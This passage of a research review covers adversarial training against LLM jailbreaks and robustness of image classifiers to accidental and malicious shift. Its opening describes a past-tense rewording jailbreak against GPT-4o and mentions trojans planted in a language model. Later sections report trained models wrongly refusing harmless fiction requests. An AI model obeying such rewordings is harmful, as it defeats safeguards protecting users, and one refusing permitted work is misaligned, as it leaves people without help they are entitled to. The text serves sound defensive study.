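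A jailbreak can be as simple as rewording a harmful request in the past tense. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, used this method to raise the attack success rate against GPT-4o from 1% to 88%, with 20 attempts per request. The shift is malicious, because they chose the wording to get past the refusal. But the same rewording worked on many models, and an ordinary user might phrase a question that way by chance. Adding past-tense examples to another model's training data made it possible to defend against the attack, which suggests that the original data had left them out.

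### Perturbing numbers instead of words

Gradient attacks move an input a small distance, but a word can't move a small distance towards another word. Earlier adversarial training for language models searched over actual tokens, which can take hundreds of thousands of model evaluations for one attack. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, instead perturbed the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the model. Their method, continuous adversarial training, has four steps:

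1. Take a harmful request, a harmful response to it and a refusal.
2. Shift the request's embeddings within a small budget, using several gradient steps, so that the harmful response becomes more likely.
3. Update the model so that, given the shifted embeddings, the refusal becomes more likely and the harmful response less likely.
4. Train on ordinary conversations as well, so that the model does not learn to refuse everything.

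Training against shifted embeddings took 299 times less computation than the earlier method. Most shifted embeddings match no real word, so resistance to them might not carry over to real prompts. It did carry over to several kinds of text attack in tests on five models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. Fu and Wang (2026) offer a partial explanation in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*. They proved an upper bound on the error under attacks on the original input, and this bound falls as training allows larger shifts to the embeddings. The proof covers a simplified linear model that solves regression problems and does not process language.

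Latent adversarial training keeps the usual adversarial training objective but applies the perturbation deeper in the network. If $f$ stands for the layers before the perturbation and $g$ for those after it, the output under attack is $g(f(x) + \delta)$ instead of $g(f(x + \delta))$.

In *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) perturbed a network's internal activations during training to make it robust to distribution shifts between development and deployment that nobody can specify beforehand. They did not expect real attackers to alter these activations directly. Deeper layers represent more abstract features, so a perturbation there might trigger a failure for which nobody has found an input.

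Casper and colleagues tested latent adversarial training on ImageNet with 18 kinds of attack that the networks had not met in training. It gave a better trade-off between ordinary accuracy and robustness than adversarial training on pixels. Pixel training usually made the network more vulnerable to the new attacks. They also planted trojans, hidden trigger phrases that produce a fixed nonsensical output, in a language model with 7 billion parameters and then trained it on clean data. Latent training removed the trojans better than embedding perturbations on one dataset and worse on another, and under some settings both methods strengthened them. They did not test jailbreaks.

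In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) perturbed four layers at once, choosing perturbations to make a specific harmful response more likely. They tested the method on Llama3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. Adding embedding and latent perturbations to ordinary refusal training reduced the success rate from 14.3% to 3.3% for attacks in which another model rewrites the request.

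### Coverage error and search error

Hu and colleagues distinguish two sources of error in these methods. Let $q$ be the distribution of prompts and harmful responses in natural language. The aim is a low risk $R_{\text{pop}}(\theta)$, which is the adversarial training objective averaged over $q$. Training can miss this aim because its prompts cover too little of natural language (coverage error) or because its gradient steps do not find the worst perturbation near each prompt (search error). Most earlier work concentrated on search error, and Hu and colleagues argue that these methods leave coverage error almost unchanged.

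The two errors roughly correspond to two kinds of jailbreak. Some prompts would draw a harmful response from many models, because the models learned from similar text. Others are fitted to the quirks of one model and rarely work on another. Training on a wider range of prompts should help with the first kind, and a better search for attacks should help with the second.

To widen the range, Hu and colleagues used a diffusion language model. Most language models write from left to right and learn only which responses follow a prompt. A diffusion model can fill in any part of a text, so it can also propose prompts that might have come before a given response. Their method, distributional adversarial training, minimises

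$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim D,\;x\sim p(x\mid y)}\Big[\max_{\delta}\big\{\log p_\theta(y\mid x+\delta) - \log p_\theta(y_{\text{ref}}\mid x+\delta)\big\}\Big] + \lambda K.$$

Here $D$ is a collection of harmful responses, $p(x \mid y)$ is the diffusion model's distribution of prompts for a response $y$, $p_\theta$ is the model in training, and $y_{\text{ref}}$ is a refusal. $K$ penalises changes in how the model handles ordinary conversations. The outer average addresses coverage error, and the inner maximum addresses search error. The size of $\delta$ had no practical limit, and its strength was controlled by the number of gradient steps, which was 20 for one model and 40 for another.

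Hu and colleagues also bound the harm from an imperfect generator. Suppose that the worst-case loss always lies between $-M$ and $M$. Suppose also that, averaged over harmful responses, the total variation distance between the generator's prompts and real ones is at most $\varepsilon$. This distance is the share of probability that would have to move to turn one distribution into the other, so $\varepsilon$ here measures the generator's error and not an attacker's budget. Moving probability from one prompt to another changes the loss on it by at most $2M$. If $R_{\text{gen}}$ is the same risk with generated prompts in place of real ones, then

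$$|R_{\text{pop}}(\theta) - R_{\text{gen}}(\theta)| \le 2M\varepsilon.$$

With $M = 5$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, for example, the two risks differ by at most 1.

The bound is correct but hard to use, because nobody can measure $\varepsilon$ for natural language. It also assumes that the inner maximum is found exactly and that the set of harmful responses is perfectly representative, so it doesn't account for search error or gaps in $D$.

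Another problem is that Hu and colleagues sampled 1,000 prompts for each harmful behaviour but trained on only the 16 that worked best. Even if the generator were perfect, the top 1.6% of its prompts would be at a distance of about 0.98 from the full distribution, and with $\varepsilon$ that close to 1 the bound guarantees almost nothing. The case for the method therefore rests on its experimental results.

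### What each remedy fixes

Hu and colleagues tested their models on 100 harmful requests. These are the percentages for which each kind of attack succeeded on Llama3-8B. The last column counts a request if any attack succeeded, including simply repeating the request many times:

| Training | Optimised strings | Rewriting by another model | Random variations | Generated prompts | Any attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
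| Undefended | 39 | 30 | 99 | 98 | 100 |
| Continuous adversarial training | 4 | 13 | 0 | 88 | 88 |
| Latent adversarial training | 9 | 15 | 0 | 94 | 94 |
| Broader data only | 20 | 13 | 88 | 23 | 88 |
| Broader data and continuous training | 8 | 8 | 0 | 32 | 36 |

Continuous training and broader data each left 88% of the requests open to some attack, but they failed on different attacks. Continuous training protects the neighbourhood of each training prompt. Random variations of a request apparently stay within that neighbourhood, while fluent prompts with quite different wording fall outside it. Broader data supplies many such prompts but doesn't protect the neighbourhood of each one, so small disturbances still work. Combining the two methods left 36% of the requests open to attack. On Qwen2.5-14B, the combination left 18% open, compared with 75% to 93% for earlier methods.

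Dékány, Balauca and colleagues (2025) had already found a similar pattern in *MixAT*. After continuous training alone, 5% of optimised strings and 40% of persuasive rewordings succeeded against the Zephyr-7B model. After training on rewordings alone, 55% of optimised strings and 2.5% of rewordings succeeded. Their method places the embedding perturbation around a reworded prompt instead of the original. With this method, 12.5% of strings and 0% of rewordings succeeded.

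When Hu and colleagues raised the number of generated training prompts for each behaviour from 1 to 16, the success rate of generated attacks on Llama3-8B fell from 54% to 22%. The choice of prompts also mattered. At equal helpfulness, a model trained on the 16 most effective of the 1,000 candidates resisted 78% of these attacks, while one trained on the 16 least effective resisted 39%.

### How much depends on the attacks in the test

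The methods in the table differ most on an attack that uses the same technique that produced the new method's training prompts, although the harmful requests came from different collections. *CHASE* (2026), which trains a defending model against an attacking one, criticises earlier work on adversarial training for testing on the same family of attacks used in training.

If the generated prompts are left out, the other four attacks together could have succeeded against Llama3-8B on at most 17% of requests after continuous training and at most 18% after the combined method, so the combined method's advantage on that model comes entirely from generated prompts. On Qwen2.5-14B, the combined method still does better without them, with at most 8% of requests succeeding, against at least 14% for continuous training. This comparison isn't quite fair, because Hu and colleagues used 40 gradient steps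 for the combined method on this model and 20 for continuous training.

The same issue explains why results for *MixAT* differ so much. Dékány and colleagues reported that at least one attack succeeded on fewer than 20% of requests, while Hu and colleagues measured 77% on Llama3-8B and 75% on Qwen2.5-14B. On Llama3-8B, generated prompts alone accounted for the 77%, and the other attacks together could have succeeded on at most 10% of requests.

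In *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment*, a different group, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), tested the combined method. They scored the harmfulness of responses from 0 to 100 under seven attacks, none of which used Hu and colleagues' generated prompts. On Llama3-8B, the method reduced the average score for optimised strings from 29.8 to 3.3. For requests disguised as code, it reduced the score only from 22.3 to 19.0, hardly better than the 19.2 achieved by targeted latent training. The generator had widened the range of prompts, but apparently not to include requests of this kind.

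Chen and colleagues suggest that the perturbations are also too alike. Earlier methods usually push the model towards one fixed harmful response, whereas real jailbreaks produce many kinds. Their method learns many perturbations at once and maximises the nuclear norm of the changes these cause in a deeper layer. This norm is the sum of a matrix's singular values, and it is highest when the changes are both large and different from each other. For two changes of length 1, it is 1.41 if they are identical and 2 if they are at right angles.

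With this method, the score for requests disguised as code fell to 8.3. In a separate test, training on the 64 most dissimilar perturbations worked as well as training on all 512. Coverage therefore seems to matter in the search for perturbations as well as in the choice of prompts, although Chen and colleagues were comparing their own method with its rivals.

Another remedy is to give more weight to difficult examples. In *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026) added distributionally robust optimisation to continuous training, using a Kullback–Leibler ball around the training examples. As in group DRO, the weight rises exponentially with the loss, but each example, rather than each group, has its own weight. For one variant of continuous training on Mistral-7B, this reduced the average success rate of four kinds of attack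 from 44.1% to 20.6%. The gains were smaller where the original defence was already strong, and too large a ball made the model less robust.

Like other sets that only reweight the data, this ball contains no new prompts, so it cannot correct coverage error. Zhang and colleagues therefore warn that their method does not guarantee robustness to attacks substantially different from those used in training.

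### Harmless requests that the model refuses

A model that refuses every request resists jailbreaks but is useless. The XSTest benchmark tests whether models refuse harmless prompts because they resemble harmful ones. The combined method reduced Llama3-8B's compliance with these harmless prompts from 66.0% to 46.4%. Continuous training alone also resulted in 46.4%, which suggests that the broader data did not reduce compliance further on that model. On Qwen2.5-14B, compliance fell from 74.8% to 54.4% with continuous training alone and to 46.4% with the combined method.

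How much this training increases wrongful refusals depends on the test. Dékány and colleagues measured 98% compliance for undefended Llama3-8B on the same benchmark, so the drop in compliance would look much larger if measured from their figure. In Chen and colleagues' tests, the combined method raised wrongful refusals by Llama3-8B from 10.0% to 27.4% on another set of borderline prompts. A developer can also accept less protection in exchange for fewer refusals. When Hu and colleagues tuned their method until compliance was close to that of the original model, the method protected against generated prompts about as well as earlier methods had.

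Latent training can reduce a model's usefulness much more. Sheshadri and colleagues reported that their version of Llama 2 still answered 96.2% of harmless requests. But in *Latent Personality Alignment*, Le, Williams-King and colleagues (2026) found that a latently trained Llama 2 answered only 13% of a different set of harmless requests, compared with 78% for the original model. Latent training also reduced Llama 3's accuracy on school mathematics problems from 75.4% to 45.8%.

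These refusals are the closest the experiments come to measuring accidental shift, since the people who write such prompts are not trying to make the model fail. The model trained in *CHASE* refused more than 70% of harmless prompts that used figurative language, asked about fictional characters' privacy, or were framed as games or stories. It answered more than 60% of factual ones. Jailbreaks often use fictional framings, so the model had learned to associate fiction with attacks. In the terms used for image models, fiction is a spurious feature, and adversarial training increased the model's reliance on it. The training protects against attackers who hide requests in stories, but it also makes the model refuse harmless requests for help with fiction.

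### Automated judges and small models

Researchers have too many responses to read, so they usually use another program to identify the harmful ones. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared the judgements of these programs with human labels. Three general-purpose language models caught between 6% and 65% of the harmful responses. A classifier built for the task caught 97%, but about one in six of the responses it flagged was harmless.

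Judges can also count failed attacks as successful. Sheshadri and colleagues used the same automated scoring system as Hu and colleagues, and after reading responses by hand they estimated that in some cases most of the attacks scored as successful had failed. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that judges also become less reliable under distribution shift, such as when they score responses to jailbreaks or responses from unfamiliar models. Adversarial training changes how a model responds, so a judge may make different errors on the defended model than on the original. Large differences, such as 88% against 36%, are less likely to be caused by judge error than differences of a few points, but the exact percentages are uncertain.

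Hu and colleagues used two models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, and most of the other experiments used models with 7 or 8 billion. All of these are small by current standards. Hu and colleagues also relied on existing attacks and did not try to design one specifically against their defence, as an opponent who adapts after deployment would.

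## Comparisons of hundreds of trained image models

In most of the experiments so far, researchers trained the same network in different ways, so differences in accuracy came from the training. Other researchers have collected hundreds of existing networks, tested them on the same shifted images and looked for patterns. These comparisons also include more unmodified photographs than the experiments do. But the networks differ in size, data and training, which makes it harder to say why one does better than another.

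### Effective and relative robustness

A network can do well on shifted images simply because it is a good classifier. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, use two measures to separate robustness from ordinary accuracy. They first plot the accuracy of standard networks on shifted images against their accuracy on ordinary ones, and fit a trend line. Let $b(x)$ be the accuracy under shift that this line predicts for a network with ordinary accuracy $x$. If a network $f$ scores $a(f)$ on ordinary images and $s(f)$ on shifted ones, its effective robustness is

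$$\rho(f) = s(f) - b(a(f)).$$

If $f'$ is a version of $f$ trained with some robustness method, its relative robustness is

$$\tau(f') = s(f') - s(f).$$

A useful method should make both numbers positive.

Suppose network A scores 80% on ordinary images and 75% on shifted ones, while network B scores 90% and 76%. B is slightly more accurate under shift, but its accuracy drops by 14 points, compared with 5 for A. If the trend line predicts 68% for A and 80% for B on the shifted images, their effective robustness is +7 and −4 points. Suppose also that A is a retrained version of a standard network that scored 78% on the shifted images. A's relative robustness is then −3 points, so the original network is the better choice for accuracy on those images.

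The second measure is necessary because a developer can raise effective robustness by damaging a network. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) points out that replacing some of a network's answers with random guesses lifts it above the trend. For example, a network on the trend line might score 95% on ordinary images and 87.5% on shifted ones in a two-class task. If it guessed half the time, it would score 72.5% and 68.8%. A trend of the shape the paper observed might predict only 66.2% on shifted images for a network with 72.5% ordinary accuracy, so the guessing network would have an effective robustness of about 2.5 points. Adversarial training usually lowers ordinary accuracy, so positive effective robustness alone is weak evidence in its favour.

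### Attack-trained networks on real photographs

Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. The models included 78 with standard training, 86 with a robustness method such as adversarial training or data augmentation, and 30 trained on much more data than ImageNet contains.

One of the natural shifts was ImageNetV2, a new test set collected by repeating the procedure behind the original one. All the standard models were less accurate on it, and their accuracy on the original test set predicted their accuracy on the new one almost perfectly ($r^2$ rounds to 1.00). On ObjectNet, which contains photographs of household objects with unusual backgrounds and viewpoints, $r^2$ was 0.95. Most robustness methods did not raise accuracy above what these trends predicted.

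Taori and colleagues then compared each model's effective robustness on ImageNetV2 with the accuracy it lost under projected gradient descent attacks. The correlation was −0.05, so resistance to attack barely predicted effective robustness on new photographs. Accuracy on common corruptions predicted it only slightly better, with a correlation of 0.24.

Adversarially trained models did better on video. Neighbouring frames look almost the same to a person, but a classifier may label one correctly and the next one wrongly. Taori and colleagues measured each model's accuracy on chosen frames, and then on the worst frame for that model among about 20 neighbours of each. The frames are unmodified, but the choice of the worst one depends on the model, as an attack does. The test therefore mixes accidental and malicious shift, and it is the kind of natural shift on which one would most expect adversarial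 training to help.

The adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on one video collection and 4.9 on another, meaning that they lost less accuracy than expected between the chosen frame and its worst neighbour. But their accuracy on the chosen frames was so low that standard models were still more accurate on the worst frames. For models based on ResNet-50, average relative robustness was −8.5 points on the first collection and −0.7 on the second.

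ImageNet-A behaves differently from the other natural shifts. It contains only photographs that a ResNet-50 got wrong, so models less accurate than ResNet-50 score close to chance. Among more accurate models, each extra point of accuracy on ImageNet comes with at least 8 points on ImageNet-A. AdvProp gained 7.0 points on ImageNet-A and 0.7 points on ImageNet, so its higher ImageNet accuracy may explain most of its gain on ImageNet-A.

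Adversarial training had its best result on ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, sculptures and other renditions. One model trained against projected gradient descent had an effective robustness of 22.7 points and a relative robustness of 5.7, so its accuracy on these images also improved in absolute terms. The model also had extra layers that filter noise out of its internal signals, so the figures combine the effects of the layers and the training.

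### Correlation and cause

These comparisons are observational, so their correlations may not be causal. Taori and colleagues found that models with high accuracy on brightened or blurred images tended to do better on several natural shifts. But models trained on brightness changes or blur did not have substantial effective robustness on those natural shifts. Another factor, perhaps network design, probably improved accuracy on both the altered images and the natural shifts.

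A correlation near zero also does not prove that adversarial training has no effect. In Kireev and colleagues' experiments, adversarial training helped with corruptions at a small perturbation budget but not at a large one. A collection containing both kinds of network could show little correlation between resistance to attack and accuracy under corruption, even if the training had changed every network's accuracy. The correlation would also depend on which networks people happened to publish.

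A comparison of existing models can still provide counterexamples. If some networks resist attacks but do no better than the trend on new photographs, then resistance to attack is not enough to ensure robustness to accidental shift, whatever the reason. The comparison can also help someone choose among models like those in the collection, since this requires only that the pattern continue to hold. Estimating the effect of adversarial training on a particular network requires training that network with and without it.

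### The dispute over artificial tests

The results on ImageNetV2 suggested that progress on computer-made corruptions might be of little use in practice. Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, disagreed. They introduced ImageNet-R and three other test sets of real images, and found that some methods that help with artificial corruptions also help with real shift. These are accuracies in per cent for a ResNet-50 unless the table names another network:

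| Training | ImageNet, same 200 classes | ImageNet-R | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 92.1 | 36.1 | 56.0 |
| Adversarial, budget 4/255 | 74.9 | 31.4 | 43.5 |
| Pretraining on ten times as much data | 93.0 | 37.2 | 55.8 |
| AugMix | 92.9 | 41.1 | 51.8 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 92.0 | 46.8 | 45.2 |
| Standard, larger network (ResNet-152) | 93.2 | 41.3 | 51.9 |

Hendrycks and colleagues designed DeepAugment, which passes each training image through a network that reproduces images and randomly distorts that network's weights and signals to alter the copy. Together with AugMix, it raised accuracy on renditions by 10.7 points with almost no loss of accuracy on ordinary images.

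Adversarial training produced the smallest difference between accuracy on ordinary and shifted images, but also the lowest accuracy on renditions. Its relative robustness here was −4.7 points, while Taori and colleagues' best case was +5.7 and Kireev and colleagues found no change in a small network. The benefit seems to depend heavily on the network and the details of training. Some benefit is plausible, because a painting changes an object's texture more than its outline, and networks learn to ignore fine detail during adversarial training.

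Hendrycks and colleagues also collected 1,000 naturally blurry photographs. Every method that helped with the artificial corruptions in ImageNet-C also helped with these. However, none of the augmentation methods they tried made much difference on a set of shopfronts from Google Street View. A standard network trained on North American shopfronts misclassified 27.2% of new ones from the same region. The error rate was 28.6% on images from an older camera and 56.7% on French shopfronts, and AugMix reduced the French figure only to 55.4%. They did not test adversarial training on the shopfronts.

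The two groups' findings are more compatible than their conclusions. Artificial blur approximates real blur well, and augmentation that disrupts texture helps with pictures whose textures are unusual, but neither resembles a change from American to French architecture. Taori and colleagues had tested whether an average over many corruptions predicts accuracy on new photographs, and they explicitly left open the possibility that a particular corruption might predict a particular natural shift. They also found that the combination of DeepAugment and AugMix had an effective robustness of 11.2 points on ImageNet-R.

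ImageNetV2 may also be a poor test of whether a robustness method helps. Hendrycks and colleagues cite an estimate that most of the fall in accuracy comes from statistical bias in how the dataset's makers selected images. Correcting for this bias reduces the fall from 11–14% to 3.6%, which leaves little for any method to improve.

### Why attacks break the usual trend

Miller and colleagues extended the study of trend lines to more than 3,000 trained models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to large networks. They plotted $\Phi^{-1}$ of each accuracy, where $\Phi(t)$ is again the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $t$. On this scale, many natural shifts gave nearly straight lines. For CIFAR-10.1, a new set of test photographs for CIFAR-10 models, the line fitted 1,060 models with an $R^2$ of 0.995. Changing a network's size, its training time or the amount of CIFAR-10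 data it was trained on only moved it along the line.

A simple calculation shows how such a line can arise and why an attacker would break it. Let the label $y$ be $+1$ or $-1$, and let the inputs be Gaussian with mean $y\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ in each of $d$ directions. A shift multiplies $\sigma$ by $\gamma$ and changes $\mu$ to $\alpha\mu + \beta\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is a direction of length 1. For a linear classifier whose weights $\theta$ also have length 1, the accuracies before and after the shift satisfy

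$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{after}) = \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{before}) + \frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\,\Delta\cdot\theta.$$

Without the last term, every classifier would lie on the same straight line. The last term depends on how far the shift points along the classifier's weights. If the direction of the shift is unrelated to the classifier, this overlap is typically about $1/\sqrt{d}$ in $d$ dimensions, so it is close to zero when $d$ is large.

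Suppose $d$ is 10,000, $\alpha/\gamma$ is 0.7 and $\beta/(\gamma\sigma)$ is 2.5. A classifier with 95% ordinary accuracy scores 87.5% after a typical random shift, plus or minus half a percentage point. An attacker who knows the classifier can point the shift directly against its weights, which makes the overlap −1 and reduces accuracy to 9%. Another classifier with the same ordinary accuracy but different weights might have an overlap of −0.5 with that shift and would then score 46%. Ordinary accuracy no longer determines accuracy under shift, because the attacker chose the shift to target one classifier.

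Real networks also depart from the trend under attack. Miller and colleagues note that standard networks usually have little or no resistance to attacks, however accurate they are, while several special training methods provide some. A developer can therefore improve accuracy under many accidental shifts just by building a better classifier, but this does not protect against an attacker.

Some accidental shifts also depart from the trend. Fog on CIFAR-10 images gave an $R^2$ of 0.990, but Gaussian noise gave only 0.44. Miller and colleagues suspected that this was because the noise was equally strong in every direction, while natural images vary much more in some directions than in others. When they matched the noise to the images' pattern of variation, $R^2$ rose to 0.93. In their Gaussian model, ridge regression raises accuracy above the trend when noise is equally strong in every direction.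 Training a linear model against Euclidean attacks resembles ridge regression, so this result may help explain why adversarial training improves accuracy in noise more reliably than under other accidental shifts.

The exception closest to medical use was a set of tissue slides from several hospitals, where accuracy on slides from familiar hospitals poorly predicted accuracy on slides from a new one. Networks that scored 95% on slides from the familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50% (chance) to 95% on slides from the new one.

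### Whether a defence survives accidental shift

The comparisons above test whether networks that resist attacks also cope with accidental shift. A related question is whether a defence still works when conditions change. Public rankings provide little evidence on this because they usually test one kind of shift at a time. *RobustBench* (2020), the best-known ranking, evaluates more than 120 models with AutoAttack and has separate tasks for attacks limited per pixel, attacks limited by Euclidean length, and common corruptions. *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023) introduced ARES-Bench, which covers both kinds of shift by testing models on four real and three artificial sets of shifted images, and under attacks with and without access to the model's internals.

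In *OODRobustBench*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested accidental and malicious shift together. They attacked images that had already changed by accident, using the kind of attack each model had been trained against. They also attacked ordinary images in six ways that were not part of the standard training, such as recolouring an image or bending it slightly. They tested 706 models, taking 187 from published work and training the rest themselves.

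The table gives the average fall in accuracy under attack, in percentage points, compared with the usual attack on ordinary images. It also gives the accuracy that they predict for a future model with perfect resistance to the usual attack, if present trends continue:

| | CIFAR-10, per-pixel limit 8/255 | CIFAR-10, Euclidean limit 0.5 | ImageNet, per-pixel limit 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average fall with accidental shift | 18 | 20 | 27 |
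| Average fall with unfamiliar attacks | 18 | 42 | 22 |
| Predicted ceiling with accidental shift | 66% | 71% | 43% |
| Predicted ceiling with unfamiliar attacks | 52% | 35% | 52% |

The size of the fall varied widely between types of accidental shift. For CIFAR-10 models with a per-pixel limit, it was 30 points in fog and 32 in low contrast. Under Gaussian noise it was 9 points on average but 46 for one published defence, which dropped from 22nd to 57th place when Li and colleagues ranked models by robustness under shift. They did not explain why this defence did so badly.

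Under most accidental shifts, a model's resistance to attack on ordinary images predicted its resistance on shifted ones, with $R^2$ above 0.9. The trend in accuracy did not guarantee this, because accuracy and resistance to attack usually trade off against each other, according to the OODRobustBench website. Developers can therefore often choose a defence using familiar images and expect it to remain a good choice after an accidental shift.

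The trend did not extend from one kind of robustness to the other. Among the CIFAR-10 models, resistance to attack on ordinary images had no evident correlation with unattacked accuracy on shifted images, and unattacked accuracy on ordinary images had none with resistance to attack on shifted images. Zarei Sabzevar and colleagues had seen signs of the same pattern in five networks. Resistance to the usual attack predicted resistance to recolouring and to attacks with larger budgets, but it had almost no correlation with resistance to bending the image or to one attack that limits perceived difference.

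The predicted ceilings are less certain than the trend itself. Li and colleagues fitted a straight line to the accuracies and extended it to 100% accuracy under the usual attack. Two models from their ranking roughly illustrate the method. One scored 52.6% under the usual attack and 31.6% with accidental shift added, and the other scored 70.7% and 44.4%. A straight line through these points reaches 65% when accuracy under the usual attack is 100%, close to the reported ceiling of 66%. On Miller and colleagues' scale, a line through the same points predicts 65% for a model that scores 90% under the usual attack and 87% for one that scores 99%, with no ceiling below 100%. Both lines fit the two models exactly, and nobody has built the much more robust models needed to test which is right.

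### Protection against accidents without protection against attackers

Li and colleagues also tested two of the leading methods from RobustBench's ranking for common corruptions. One, CARD-Deck, uses compressed networks. The other comes from Kireev and colleagues' work on adversarial training with small budgets. The table compares these with three adversarially trained networks, using accuracies on CIFAR-10 in per cent and attacks with a budget of 8/255:

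| Network | Unaltered | Under attack | Accidental shift | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARD-Deck | 96.5 | 1.0 | 83.5 | 0.5 |
| Kireev and colleagues' method | 94.7 | 0.1 | 80.3 | 0.0 |
| Ordinary adversarial training, small network | 83.4 | 49.4 | 64.6 | 30.2 |
| Several attacks, losses equalised | 78.0 | 43.3 | 59.9 | 26.2 |
| Highest-ranked defence on ordinary images | 93.2 | 70.7 | 76.0 | 44.4 |

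The accidental shift here is half common corruptions and half natural shift. CARD-Deck and the method from Kireev and colleagues both scored above 80% under this shift, yet an attacker could defeat them on almost every image. They are the clearest counterexample to the idea that a model that copes with accidental shift will also resist attack.

The opposite comparison is less extreme. The highest-ranked defence scored 76.0% under accidental shift, only 7.5 points below CARD-Deck, and classified 44.4% of images correctly when an attacker also altered them. Its network is much larger than the small one in the table, so the training method alone doesn't explain the difference between those two rows. A developer who has the resources for such a network loses some protection against accidents but gains a great deal of protection against attackers.

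The fourth row gives results for Ibrahim and colleagues' combination of several attacks with risk extrapolation, the method designed for accidental shift. It did slightly worse than ordinary adversarial training in every column. Li and colleagues still consider combinations of this kind promising, and suggest using groups of data, rather than attacks, as the different domains.

### New domains and a new hospital

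Alhamoud, Hammoud and colleagues (2022), in *Generalizability of Adversarial Robustness Under Distribution Shifts*, compared far fewer models but trained them under matched conditions, which makes cause easier to judge. They used the DomainBed approach of training on several domains and testing on another. Their networks started from ImageNet pretraining and then learned from an equal mix of ordinary images and images attacked with a budget of 2/255. These are accuracies in per cent, with AutoAttack as the attack:

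| Dataset | Standard training, new domain | Adversarial training, new domain | Adversarial training, familiar domains, attacked | Adversarial training, new domain, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 80.2 | 75.3 | 76.0 | 56.7 |
| OfficeHome | 58.9 | 52.2 | 52.3 | 34.0 |
| VLCS | 74.6 | 69.2 | 58.8 | 47.1 |
| Terra Incognita | 44.1 | 27.5 | 52.9 | 4.0 |
| Tissue slides | 93.6 | 91.4 | 83.3 | 61.0 |

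Adversarial training reduced average accuracy in the new domain on all five datasets. The loss on the tissue slides may be due to chance, since it is smaller than the variation between training runs, but the loss on Terra Incognita, the photographs of wild animals, is much too large to be chance. Xin and colleagues had found no loss on the same photographs, so the effect of adversarial training on accuracy must depend on how researchers carry it out.

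Much of the resistance to attack carried over to new domains, except on the animal photographs, where it almost disappeared. On tissue slides from a hospital absent from the training data, adversarial training raised accuracy under attack from 0.1% to 61.0%. A hospital worried about altered scans would gain a lot from this training and lose little. But it did not solve the problem of accidental shift between hospitals, since standard networks were at least as accurate on unaltered slides.

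Alhamoud and colleagues also tested randomised smoothing, a defence with a mathematical guarantee. It classifies many noisy copies of an image and returns the most common answer. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ and a share $p$ of the copies receive that answer, then no change with a Euclidean length below

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter the result. This is the same relation between errors in noise and distance to an error that Ford and colleagues used, turned into a guarantee for the smoothed classifier.

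The calculation uses only the image and the classifier, so it is valid for images from any domain. It guarantees that the classifier's answer will not change within a certain distance of the image, but that answer may already be wrong. On PACS, the average guaranteed distance was only about 6% shorter in new domains than in familiar ones. On tissue slides, the fall was four times as large. The visual difference between domains, by a standard measure of image similarity, did not predict how much the guaranteed distance fell.

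### More data and larger networks

Taori and colleagues found that training on larger and more varied datasets was the only approach that helped with several natural shifts, but the gains were small and uneven. One network trained on 1 billion Instagram images had an effective robustness of 1.5 points on shifts such as ImageNetV2, while another trained on 300 million images scored −0.23. In the best case they cite, the drop in accuracy on ImageNetV2 shrank from 8.6% to 7.5%.

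More data may also help simply because it includes the test conditions. Hendrycks and colleagues found that pretraining on Instagram images cut one network's error rate on renditions, such as cartoons, from 57.5% to 24.2%, while ten times as much ImageNet-style data hardly helped a ResNet-50. Instagram is full of drawings and other artwork, which ImageNet's makers had excluded, so renditions may not have been a shift for the network pretrained on Instagram images.

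The same doubt applies to CLIP, a family of models that learn from images and captions on the web and can classify photographs without further training. Miller and colleagues tested two CLIP models this way on a new set of photographs for CIFAR-10, and both were slightly above the usual trend. But training a pretrained network further on a specific task often returned it to the trend, as with CIFAR-10 and satellite images, though not with photographs from wildlife cameras.

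Testing web-trained models fairly requires images unlike anything on the web. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) showed that LAION, a large web collection used to train such models, already contains noise, blur and the other effects in ImageNet-C. They designed six stranger distortions, including rebuilding a photograph as a mosaic of other pictures, covering it with stickers and cutting it into bent vertical lines. They tested 58 models and 19 people on images in 16 classes, and adjusted the strongest version of each distortion until either people or a standard vision transformer could only guess.

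The best models matched or beat the best people overall. The models were far more accurate on stickers, overlapping shapes and a chequerboard of light and dark squares. On the other three distortions, people and models were about equal, though people beat every model on the strongest vertical lines. The comparison favours the models somewhat, because it takes the best of 58 models for each distortion but the best of only 19 people. Still, earlier tests had found people far ahead, so the improvement is real, and the models had not seen these distortions in training.

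Models and people often made different mistakes. Li, Klein and colleagues think the models probably use background pixels among other clues, which would help in this test but could fail when an object appears in an unusual place. Training on other images with the same six distortions still helped a great deal, improving one large network from 24.6% to 67.4% on stickers and from 51.2% to 93.6% on vertical lines. The benchmark does not include attackers, and its distortions do not depend on the model.

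Extra data also helps models resist attacks when developers combine it with adversarial training. In Li and colleagues' comparison, it improved resistance to attack under accidental shift by more than the trend predicted, and computer-generated images worked about as well as real ones. Under accidental shift, larger networks also improved more than the trend predicted, but against unfamiliar attacks they gained less, because most of their extra resistance applied only to the attacks they had trained on.

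## Evidence from systems with real opponents or real-world conditions

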